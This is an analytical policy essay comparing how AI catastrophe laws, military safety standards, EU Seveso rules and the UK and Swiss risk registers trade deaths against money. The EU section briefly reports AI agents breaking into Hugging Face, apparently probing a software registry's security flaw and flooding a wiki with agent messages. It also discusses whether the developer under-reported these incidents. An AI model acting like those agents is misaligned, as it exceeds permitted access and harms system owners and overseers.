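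To illustrate such a model, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate, the loss rises eightfold to $800 million. If the success rate then doubles again, the loss reaches $1.6 billion.

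Yearly losses have passed $1 billion, but individual attacks have not become worse, so the total is of little use for a threshold that applies to single incidents. Testing the states' threshold would require an estimate of the chance of one very large attack. That chance depends more on shared software and self-spreading programs than on the number of criminals.

The damage figure in such a model also includes the errors in the estimates behind it. If the $2 million comes from a survey dominated by a few large answers, careful work on hacking skill can't correct it. The model can still give a fairly good estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk, because an error in the cost per attack changes the results with and without AI by the same factor, but its dollar total is much less reliable. Unless the researchers put a dollar value on deaths and add it, the model counts an attack on a hospital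 only by what it costs the hospital.

Real intrusions by AI agents have not yet led to better estimates of losses. There appears to be no public estimate of what the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face cost the company or its users. If the agents destroyed little, most of the cost would be the time engineers spent investigating and securing systems, and it is doubtful that the state laws would count that as property damage.

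## Military and industrial safety rules that pair deaths with money

Thresholds that pair deaths with money are older than AI policy. In 1994, European authorities adopted a scale that scores industrial accidents by both. The US military's safety standard has paired a death with a sum of money since at least 2000. These rules start at one death or a few million dollars or euros, far below the limits in the AI laws, so officials apply them often.

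### One death or $10 million

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard for judging hazards in military equipment, including software. An engineer works out what accident a hazard could cause and assigns it to one of four severity categories. Meeting any one criterion in a category is enough. The table compares the money limits with those in the previous edition, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000).

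| Category | People | Money, 2000 edition | Money, 2012 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | More than $1 million | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in the hospital | $200,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost workday | $10,000 to $200,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
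| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost workday | $2,000 to $10,000 | Less than $100,000 |

Irreversible significant damage to the environment is also Catastrophic, and reversible significant damage is Critical.

The criteria for people stayed the same, so the implied exchange rate in the top category rose from $1 million to $10 million per death. US consumer prices rose by only about a third over those 12 years. Rodriguez (2012), in the conference slides *MIL-STD-882E*, attributed the increase to "today's program dollars", which presumably means that military programs had become more expensive. The new figure was close to the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life in 2012, $9.1 million, but this is probably a coincidence, since each new boundary is ten times the one below it.

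The change affected who had to approve a risk. The standard combines severity and probability into a risk level, and higher levels require approval from more senior officials. Suppose a fault could destroy $5 million of equipment and is likely to do so at some point in the equipment's life. Under the 2000 edition's suggested tables, the risk was High, and a military service's top acquisition executive had to accept it. Under the 2012 edition, the same loss is only Critical and the risk is Serious, so an official one level down can accept it. The risk from an equally likely fault that could kill someone is High in both editions.

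The 2000 edition also advised each program to set its own dollar values based on the system's size. A drone program might have used $100,000 and a warship program $100 million, so the same department would have paired a death with two sums that differed by a factor of 1,000. The 2012 edition still allows other definitions, but only with formal approval.

The military uses a lower dollar threshold for accidents that have already happened. The Naval Safety Command puts an accident in its most serious class if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, or at least $2.5 million of property damage, or if it destroys an aircraft. The criteria for death and disability match those of the Catastrophic category, which has a damage threshold of $10 million. If these thresholds were prices for a death, the price would be $10 million during design and $2.5 million after an accident.

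MIL-STD-882E differs from the state AI laws in what it counts as monetary loss. Its definition includes the cost of injuries and illness along with repairs, replacement, environmental cleanup and fines, so it adds some of the harm to people to the damage, which California's rule never does. If a crash does $9.2 million of damage to an aircraft and treating the crew costs $900,000, the $10.1 million total makes the accident Catastrophic even if everyone recovers. The definition does not mention lost operating time.

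The 2012 edition is still in force in amended form. *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in GlobalSpec's standards catalog, lists the September 2023 amended version as the most current. Slides from 2024 in the conference archive of NDIA, a defense industry association, describe plans for a new edition, 882F, if reviewers recommend and approve it. The new edition does not appear to have come out yet.

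### Reporting accidents under Seveso III

The EU's Seveso III directive covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as fuel depots and chemical plants. A member state must notify the European Commission of a major accident that meets any one of the criteria in the directive's annex *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*. Several of the criteria set lower thresholds for harm outside the site than for harm inside it.

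| Harm | Inside the site | Outside the site |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| People in the hospital for at least 24 hours | 6 | 1 |
| Property damage | €2 million | €500,000 |

These limits imply different prices for a death or an injury inside and outside the site. Dividing the money limit by the number of people gives €2 million per death inside and €500,000 outside. For a hospital stay, the higher figure is outside, at €500,000 compared with about €333,000 inside. The limits make more sense as separate judgments about which accidents the Commission should hear about. Workers have some training and protective equipment, so an injured neighbor is a clearer sign than an injured worker that an accident got out of control.

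The directive measures disruption in person-hours rather than money. A loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service that lasts more than two hours counts if the number of people multiplied by the number of hours reaches 1,000. If 400 people lose electricity for three hours (1,200 person-hours), the state must notify the Commission. The AI laws have no such measure. If a cyberattack cut off power to 200,000 people for ten hours (2 million person-hours), those laws would count only the resulting injuries, deaths and property damage.

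Under Seveso III, a state must also report any fire, explosion or accidental release involving at least 5 percent of the quantity that would put a site in the directive's stricter tier, even if nobody is hurt. California's rough counterpart, a duty to report unauthorized access to a model's weights before any harm occurred, was dropped from the final act. Under the directive, states should also report near misses of particular technical interest that meet none of the numerical criteria.

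The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows how often states use these rules. The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022. Between 2019 and 2022, its accident database recorded 62 major accidents, or roughly one a year for every 700 sites, along with 24 near misses and one other event. Some reports were still unfinished. Thirty-five accidents reached the €2 million limit for damage inside the site, more than the 21 that involved deaths.

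The text of the same report gives 40 deaths over the four years, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24, and the Commission does not explain the difference. Published casualty figures can therefore conflict even at closely regulated sites. The conflict matters little for notification because the first death is enough to require it. Under a threshold of 50 deaths, whether a law applied could depend on which of two such figures was used.

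### A scale that France split into four

National authorities adopted the European scale of industrial accidents in February 1994 to help apply an earlier Seveso directive. The scale has six levels for each of 18 measures, of which two cover the quantity of dangerous material, seven people and society, five the environment, and four economic losses. An accident's overall score was originally its highest level on any measure, so a spill that required the cleanup of 200 kilometers of river scored 6, the same as an explosion that killed 50 workers.

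BARPI (2019), the French government bureau that analyzes industrial accidents, explains that a single score caused difficulties because it covered completely different kinds of consequences. After a consultation in 2003, France kept the 18 measures and their levels but began to publish four scores for each accident, one for each group of measures.

| Level | Workers killed | Members of the public killed | Damage on site, in 1993 prices | Damage per worker's death, at the lower limits |
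|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | €0.5–2 million | €0.5 million |
| 3 | 2–5 | – | €2–10 million | €1 million |
| 4 | 6–19 | 1 | €10–50 million | €1.7 million |
| 5 | 20–49 | 2–5 | €50–200 million | €2.5 million |
| 6 | 50 or more | 6 or more | €200 million or more | €4 million |

The implied exchange rate between deaths and money rises eightfold from level 2 to level 6 of the European scale, but falls toward the top of the scale that Saeri and colleagues used for AI risks. The European scale also gives much more weight to deaths among the public than among workers, since six deaths among residents score as high as 50 among workers. When human and economic harm are scored separately, nobody has to rank one against the other, so neither the rising rate nor the choice of boundaries affects that ranking.

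The European scale is not meant for attacks, but it can be applied to the three hypothetical events from the opening section. The chemical attack that kills 60 people would score 6 for human consequences, and the cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property would score 6 for economic consequences. The event with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage would score 6 for both if at least six of the dead were members of the public. Four separate scores would make this third event, which California's rule misses, stand out, whereas a single score would rate all three events equally.

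The scale also avoids two problems with California's $1 billion limit. It measures lost production separately from property damage, so an analyst can record a long shutdown without deciding whether lost income is property. Its money limits are in 1993 prices, so inflation does not gradually lower their real value. If prices have doubled since then, a loss of €100 million today counts as €50 million.

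French officials use the scale mainly to decide quickly how to respond to an accident. BARPI's *L'évaluation des accidents potentiellement majeurs*, a guide to classifying accidents, explains that an early classification helps them decide whether to notify the Commission, send inspectors or involve the accident investigation bureau. The guide marks the measures they need first. It also lets experts classify an event as an accident when the scale doesn't capture the harm, for example if residents endure polluting smoke for at least two hours.

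### Why the pairing causes little trouble

The exchange rates in these rules look at least as arbitrary as those in the AI laws, yet they seem to do little harm. One reason is that each rule applies to one organization or one type of site. The Department of Defense generally owns the equipment, employs many of the people at risk and pays for safer designs, so it bears much of the loss whether a fault kills a pilot or destroys an aircraft. Chemical plants have different owners, but the same fire or toxic release can injure workers and wreck equipment. A fire that destroys €2 million of equipment without hurting anyone might have killed someone on a busier shift. Property damage therefore helps indicate danger to people, even if €2 million is a poor equivalent for a death.

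The assets are also easier to value. A plant's owner can usually find out the cost of replacing a tank, and the Naval Safety Command's rule on destroyed aircraft requires no estimate.

Accidents happen often enough for officials to check whether a limit is in the right place. BARPI's *What is ARIA?*, a description of its accident database, reports about 1,200 new entries a year. If the Commission thought €2 million was too low, its staff could review the 35 accidents above that limit and see which ones they had learned nothing from. However, none of these documents derives its money figures from accident records, and there is little sign that anyone has used such records to match a sum of money to a death.

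A mistake in the ratio of deaths to money usually has limited consequences. If the Seveso limit for damage is too low, officials write some unnecessary reports. A military limit that is too high could be serious, because a less senior official may accept a risk that deserved more attention, but engineers must still record the hazard and try to reduce it.

### What the AI definitions lack

AI catastrophe definitions meet few of these conditions. A nerve agent attack and a cyberattack on 300 companies work by different mechanisms, so $1 billion of destroyed data doesn't suggest that 50 people nearly died. The developer doesn't own the damaged property and may not know who does. Much of it is data, which has no obvious replacement price. There have been too few AI catastrophes to show whether 50 people and $1 billion are sensible thresholds. The definitions also serve different purposes. They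 can determine what a company must study, when it must report an incident or, as in Illinois SB 3444, whether victims can sue it.

A defender of the state laws could make a convincing case for keeping separate limits for deaths and damage, because each limit triggers a report on its own and the two need not represent equal harm. Seveso III supports this argument, since it uses at least two different ratios between a death and property damage, and the Commission can still learn from each accident.

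It is less convincing as a defense of limits as high as these. Seveso III starts at one death, and $1 billion is several hundred times its limit for damage inside a site. An event that falls just short of both Seveso limits is small, and member states can still report it as a near miss. With the higher limits, an event with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage would fall short of both. The state laws set lower limits for stolen weights and loss of control, but these cover only injuries and deaths, not property.

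The reply also leaves open how a developer should divide its effort before anything has happened, such as how much of a limited testing budget to spend on preventing help with nerve agents and how much on preventing autonomous hacking. The military standard partly solves this by taking probability into account, so two hazards in the same severity category can have different risk levels. For example, a fault that could kill someone is rated High if it is likely to happen at some point in an item's life, but only Medium if its probability is below about one in a million. The state laws set no probability levels, so each developer must choose how to rank the two dangers.

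## National risk registers: one scale for unlike hazards

A government preparing for emergencies must divide its effort among pandemics, floods, nerve agents and cyberattacks, much as an AI developer must divide its testing budget. The United Kingdom and Switzerland publish assessments that rank such dangers together. British officials score seven kinds of harm and combine the scores into one overall level from 1 to 5. Swiss officials convert 12 kinds of harm to francs and add them.

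### The British bands

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They then estimate how likely it is and how much it would harm human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behavior, security, the environment and international relations.

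Each kind of harm gets a score from 0 to 5. The previous edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the bands for three measures. The last column below shows the lowest sum of money in each band divided by the lowest number of deaths.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties (injured or ill) | Economic cost | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
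| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5 (catastrophic) | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

The overlaps in the casualty column are in the original. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes level 3 of the 2026 edition in the same terms, so the bands have probably not changed.

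From level 2 up, the implied monetary value of a death roughly doubles with each level, because the money bands grow tenfold and the death bands about fivefold. The implied value also rises on the European accident scale.

On the British scale, an attack that kills 60 people scores 3 for deaths. The shutdown of Jaguar Land Rover, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated cost £1.9 billion, scores 4 for economic cost, so it ranks one level higher if no other harms are counted. The state AI laws use a threshold instead of a ranking. The 60 deaths meet it, but the shutdown probably doesn't, because most of the loss was in output.

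British officials have long taken the opposite approach to economic harm. The 2015 edition of the UK register defined it as the effect on the whole economy "rather than the cost of repairs". Under that definition, a long outage at a carmaker would count almost in full, but a cyberattack that destroyed replaceable equipment without interrupting much work might count for little.

At the exchange rate used for the Jaguar Land Rover estimate, $1 billion is about £760 million. The states' two limits therefore both fall in level 3 of the British scale, with 50 deaths near the bottom of the band and £760 million near the top. OpenAI's thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars both fall in level 5. The bands are so wide that deaths and economic damage can be rated equally severe at either $20 million or $100 million per death.

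### Combining seven scores into one

The British government has described its rule for combining the scores in different ways. In 2015 the overall impact was the mean of five scores: deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact. In 2025 the government wrote only that it "combined" seven scores. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. This seems to mean that the highest score sets the overall impact, but the guide gives no formula.

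One change between the last two editions supports this reading. In the 2025 matrix, a water supply failure had an impact of 1, the lowest level. In 2026 officials raised it to 5 because further analysis had found much more significant effects on essential services. If the impact were the mean of seven scores, raising one score from 0 to 5 would add only about 0.7. Either the highest score largely decides the impact, or officials also raised several other scores and the guide does not mention those increases.

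The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose officials score the chemical attack and the carmaker's shutdown on the five dimensions from 2015, using today's bands for deaths and cost. The other scores are assumptions.

| | Deaths | Illness or injury | Disruption | Economic harm | Psychological impact | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
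| Carmaker's shutdown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 |

The shutdown ranks first by highest score, but the attack ranks first by mean score. The mean gives each of the five dimensions a weight of 20 percent, and a government could choose other weights. If economic harm had half the total weight and the other four dimensions shared the rest equally, the attack would score about 1.6 and the shutdown about 2.3. The shutdown ranks first whenever the weight on economic harm is above about 37 percent. A government can't determine the right weight by measuring deaths or costs.

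Using the highest score avoids the need for weights. It also gives a high rating to a disaster that does one kind of severe harm, such as a financial collapse that scores 5 for economic cost and 0 for everything else, whereas a mean would give it a low one. However, it has the same weakness as the medical chatbot study's rule. The event with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage rates no higher than it would for the worse of those two harms alone.

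Under this rule, the result also depends heavily on whichever dimension is hardest to judge. If officials thought a chemical attack would cause enough public outrage to score 5 for behavior, they could rate it catastrophic even if they expected only 60 deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older internal guide to the classified assessment. The guide has detailed indicators for human welfare, including deaths, evacuations and temporary shelter, but only one for the economy. Officials enter their estimates in a spreadsheet, and a central team turns them into scores.

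### Switzerland's price list

Switzerland puts a price on nearly every harm, so it doesn't need separate weights for different scores. In the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026), panels of six to 25 experts estimate the damage from each scenario on 12 indicators. The office converts each estimate to francs at a fixed rate, which is meant to reflect roughly what society would spend to avoid one more unit of the harm.

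| Harm | Price in Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| One serious injury or illness | 50,000 |
| One minor injury or illness | 1,500 |
| One square kilometer of damaged ecosystem, for a year | 330,000 |
| One person without drinking water, for a day | 500 |
| One person without telecommunications, for a day | 50 |
| One person without rail transport, for a day | 5 |
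| One franc of lost assets, response costs or lost output | 1 |

Switzerland values a death at roughly $9 million, based on its value of a statistical life. On its scale, a serious injury counts for less than 1 percent of a death, compared with 10.5 percent for a level 3 injury under the US federal fractions and 100 percent under the state AI laws. Swiss and US medical categories don't match exactly, but that can't explain such a large difference. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet California's threshold but add only CHF 2.6 million to a Swiss total.

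The Swiss method also settles several questions that California's act leaves open. Lost output and response costs count as much as damaged property. A fall in share prices can also count as a lost asset, unless the experts have already included it as lost output.

The experts count both direct and indirect deaths but subtract those that would have happened anyway. In a heat wave, for example, they leave out people who would have died of dehydration in an ordinary summer. The Minnesota economists' estimate of extra deaths in hospitals under cyberattack would fit this rule well. The experts count people who die of their injuries only as deaths, to avoid counting them twice.

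The office also sorts each kind of harm into eight classes. The first class ends at ten deaths or CHF 50 million, the second at 30 deaths or CHF 150 million, and the third at 100 deaths or CHF 500 million. Every boundary equals CHF 5 million per death, up to 10,000 deaths or CHF 50 billion. None of the AI scales discussed earlier keeps this ratio constant. The other CHF 2.4 million in the price of a death represents lost labor and consumer spending, and the office adds it directly to the total to keep the class boundaries unchanged.

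The table applies both countries' methods to four events, at about 0.8 francs to the dollar. It counts only deaths and financial loss.

| Event | 50 people or $1 billion of property damage | British level, by highest score | Swiss total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths, no damage | Met | 3 | CHF 444 million |
| No deaths, $1.2 billion of property damage | Met | 3 | CHF 960 million |
| 45 deaths, $900 million of property damage | Not met | 3 | CHF 1.05 billion |
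| No deaths, £1.9 billion of economic loss | Probably not met | 4 | About CHF 2 billion |

The third event ranks above the first two on the Swiss total, as it does on the earlier dollar sums, but not under the state rule or the British levels.

### Prices without evidence

Decades of research support the Swiss price of a death, but the office set the weights for interrupted services itself. Essential services such as drinking water have a weight of 1, very important ones such as telecommunications 0.1, and important ones such as rail transport 0.01. The office concedes in a footnote that "there is no scientific basis for the weighting" and that it developed the factors while applying the method.

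These factors can decide a ranking. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off telecommunications for two million people for three days. That is six million person-days at CHF 50 each, or CHF 300 million, which is less than the CHF 444 million for 60 deaths. If the office raised the factor for telecommunications from 0.1 to 0.15, the outage would come to CHF 450 million and rank above the deaths. It would be hard to argue that 0.1 reflects public preferences better than 0.15.

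Four other indicators have no natural unit: violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation and loss of public confidence in the government. Experts choose a class for the harm from written descriptions, and the office gives it the value of a typical financial loss in the same class. A loss of confidence lasting "a few to several weeks", with large demonstrations, is counted as CHF 870 million. One lasting "several weeks", with isolated mass demonstrations or even strikes, is counted as CHF 2.7 billion.

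The difference between those two descriptions is CHF 1.83 billion, or about 247 deaths at the Swiss price. If experts chose the first description for the chemical attack, it would total CHF 1.3 billion and still rank below the carmaker's shutdown. If they chose the second, it would total CHF 3.1 billion and rank first. In both cases, public opinion of the government would add more to the total than the 60 deaths.

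A strong argument for the method is that leaving these harms out would value them at zero. A terrorist attack affects confidence and public order, and California's rule gives those effects no weight. Because the Swiss office publishes its prices, a critic can change one and recalculate the total. But the franc total for a politically sensitive event is less reliable than the one for a flood.

### Choosing the scenario

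Officials have to decide which version of each hazard to compare before anyone scores the harm. Swiss officials outline three versions (significant, major and extreme) and use the major one for the ranking. In the major versions, an earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5, and an electricity shortage is a 30 percent cut in supply, with 12 weeks of restrictions. An outbreak of animal disease requires culling several thousand to 10,000 mammals, or several hundred thousand poultry.

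No unit makes these three equally "major". If officials compared an extreme earthquake (magnitude of about 7) with a major electricity shortage, the earthquake would rise in the damage ranking because they had chosen a more severe label for it. Both countries partly correct for this by also estimating likelihood, since more extreme scenarios are rarer. The Swiss office also holds workshops at the end to compare results across all hazards. In the latest analysis, the greatest risks were a pandemic and an electricity shortage, Swissinfo reported.

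The state AI laws have less of this problem because they fix the amount of harm and let the scenario vary. A developer has to consider any listed route to that much harm. But the laws don't give it a specific scenario to score, so two developers could have very different attacks in mind.

### Attacks and accidents on one chart

A stronger objection to ranking terrorism with floods concerns likelihood rather than damage. Records of past rainfall help to estimate how often a river will flood, but attackers adapt to defenses, so records of past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones.

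The British government gives both attacks and other risks a percentage likelihood. For an attack, analysts base this on the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. The government describes the resulting score as suitable for "like-for-like comparison" with accidents and natural hazards. But the percentage covers two years for attacks, because threats change quickly, and five years for other risks. A 5 percent chance over two years is about 2.5 percent a year, while a 5 percent chance over five years is about 1 percent a year. An attack with the same percentage as a flood can therefore be about 2.5 times as likely in a given year.

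In Switzerland, experts estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards but only the "plausibility" of attacks, which they judge from four indicators. They add up the damage from both kinds of event in francs. This is reasonable because the chance of an attack rests on a different kind of evidence, but 60 deaths are the same harm whether a nerve agent or a burst dam caused them.

British officials also group some attack scenarios to protect sensitive information and plot each group at its average score, which can hide a severe attack. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the same practice for an earlier edition. Suppose three cyberattacks on infrastructure score 2 and a fourth scores 5. Their average is 2.75, which suggests a moderate risk. But each level represents about ten times the economic cost of the one below, so the fourth attack could cost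 1,000 times as much as any of the others.

In the 2025 matrix, cyberattacks on infrastructure, as a group, were at level 3, while a failure of the national electricity network was at level 5. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted an earlier edition's warning that a cyberattack on the gas supply could kill people by leaving them without heating. The group's average doesn't show how many deaths the worst of those attacks might cause.

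### What one number hides

A single level can also mislead readers about what kind of harm to expect. Infosecurity Magazine reported that some of the new cyber scenarios in the 2026 register "could theoretically result in mass casualties". It listed the impact of an attack on data centers as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds. Those figures match the full ranges for level 3. If the highest score decides the level, the scenario could have reached level 3 on cost or disrupted services alone, with few or no deaths. Professional Security, another trade publication, calls the British impact score an "amalgam of factors".

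The top level of the scale covers events of very different sizes. An event with 1,001 deaths is catastrophic, and so is a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands. The 2026 guide assumes that up to half the population could develop symptoms in a future pandemic. That scenario has the same impact score as a water failure, level 5, even though the pandemic might kill far more people. Swiss experts can enter a specific number of deaths instead of a class, so their total can keep rising with the number of deaths.

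Publishing the separate scores along with the total would solve much of this. The Swiss office does so in part, with a diagram of each hazard's different impacts. Planners can use the diagram to see whether an event would require hospital beds or generators, which they can't tell from a total. France's four scores for industrial accidents serve the same purpose.

The British government's best defense is that it uses the register for planning, which does not require an exact order. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* calls the register a planning tool and not a prediction. Many different events have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and the government prepares for those consequences whatever the cause. According to the older guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, the matrix helps officials decide which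 risks need their own plan and which generic plans can cover. The generic plans would still exist if officials rated a cyberattack at level 3 when it should be a 4.

That defense works for a threshold that triggers a report or a safety plan, as in the state AI laws, but less well for a liability shield like Illinois SB 3444, where an exact count matters.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Both the British register and the state AI laws cover discrete events. The Cabinet Office removed serious and organized crime from the register in 2023, although it costs the country at least £37 billion a year. A single event that costly would be rated level 5. But the crime is ongoing and calls for policy changes more than an emergency response, so the government now assesses such "chronic" risks separately. The 300 thefts of $5 million each in the California example raise the same difficulty on a smaller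 scale.

The older guide let officials turn a chronic risk into a scenario by describing an increase over a set period, such as a doubling of fraud over two years. An AI threshold could likewise count the additional losses from many small attacks in a year. Someone would then have to estimate the losses that would have occurred without AI, which is harder than adding up the damage from one attack.

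The British government also classes AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide requires the departments responsible for each risk to show how AI and other chronic risks could make an emergency worse, and says that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. A nerve agent attack by people who had a chatbot's help would appear in the register as a chemical attack, and its 60 deaths would score the same as 60 deaths in any other attack. Officials can rank it without deciding how much the chatbot contributed, whereas under California's act the chatbot's contribution helps determine whether the deaths count.

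## The European Union: separate kinds of harm with no common number

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident without a number of deaths or a sum of money. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
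- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* has the same definition as before.

A single death is enough. The other harms must be serious, except for breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so read literally, even a minor breach counts, while minor property damage doesn't. A disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible, a demanding condition because engineers usually restore power or water within days.

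California, New York and Illinois use the same paired threshold to decide which risks a developer must assess and, for the most part, which incidents it must report. The AI Act instead uses its definition of "serious incident" for reports and its definition of "systemic risk" for assessments.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

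### Deadlines for each kind of harm

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Where the Act requires reporting "without undue delay", the Code sets a deadline in days for each kind of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarizes these deadlines.

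| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day deadline applies to a kind of event that the Act's definition doesn't mention.

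Urgency explains the order of the reporting deadlines better than severity does. Authorities may still be able to contain a breach or an outage that is affecting more people every hour, but they can't reverse a death. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the deadlines as depending on the severity of the incident, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a death would then be less severe than a cybersecurity breach. On the urgency view, the drafters didn't have to decide how long a power cut must last to be as bad as a death.

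California has nearly the opposite priorities. Its shortest deadline, 24 hours, is for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and it has no special deadline for infrastructure.

The European deadlines also avoid the problem of the cyberattack whose estimated cost triples in six months. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day deadline for infrastructure starts when the developer learns that its model caused the disruption or that there is reasonable suspicion it did. For property, $400 million of known damage in the first week would count as serious on any sensible reading, so the developer wouldn't need to wait for a final total.

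### What "serious" means

The European Commission has explained what counts as a serious incident only for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These providers report to national authorities. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft guidance. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft does not address the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published.

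Under the draft, serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, hospitalization, and bodily impairment, even if temporary. California's act, by contrast, leaves "serious injury" undefined. A developer of a general-purpose model could use the draft's reading but is not required to. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and Latham & Watkins notes that the Code also leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives developers some leeway.

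OpenAI had to decide how to use that leeway after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It reported the break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

OpenAI did not report another incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and said it could not confirm the rest.

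There are conflicting accounts of a third incident. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers who investigated the incident attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Hennis could not fit the episode clearly into any of the Act's four kinds of harm. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property.

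Hennis and Swissinfo both interpreted the Commission's September 7 statement as confirming that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not. The spokesman is quoted as confirming only "an incident report", so he may have meant the one about Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three incidents, which fits Euractiv's suggestion that the company interprets its reporting duty narrowly.

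On the public evidence, none of the three incidents comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. A lawyer could therefore say with some confidence that they don't meet the paired threshold in the US state laws, but the answer under European law depends on how an adjective is interpreted.

The Code gives developers a reason to record smaller events. Developers must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks, and must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. An attempted attack that did no damage could matter to these assessments even if the developer had no duty to report it.

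### Systemic risk and the return of numbers

Systemic risk is the Act's counterpart to California's catastrophic risk. The European Commission defines a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

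The Act sets a number for which models it covers, but not for how much harm is significant. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Each developer that signs the Code therefore has to set its own standard. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and defines which risks are acceptable. For the main risks, it must use measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may proceed with a model only if the risks meet its criteria. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observes that developers decide for themselves what risk is acceptable but must fix the criteria in advance.

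At this stage, the Code lets developers express severity in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in figures. Its example of a fully numerical estimate pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A 2 to 4 percent yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs €1 billion to €3 billion would fit that example, but a 1 percent chance of a nerve agent attack that kills 60 people would fit only if the developer converted the deaths into money. That conversion would introduce an exchange rate between deaths and money, which the Act avoids, although the Code also lets developers estimate deaths separately. OpenAI wrote one document for both the EU and California, which brought back both of California's limits.

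This freedom makes it hard to compare developers. In the example, the expected loss is between €20 million and €120 million a year. If a competitor rates its cyber risk "moderate", a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous. Even two developers that both write "moderate" may mean losses that differ by a factor of 100. Outsiders usually can't ask what the words mean, but the AI Office at least can, because it receives unredacted copies of the frameworks with the reasons for each developer's criteria.

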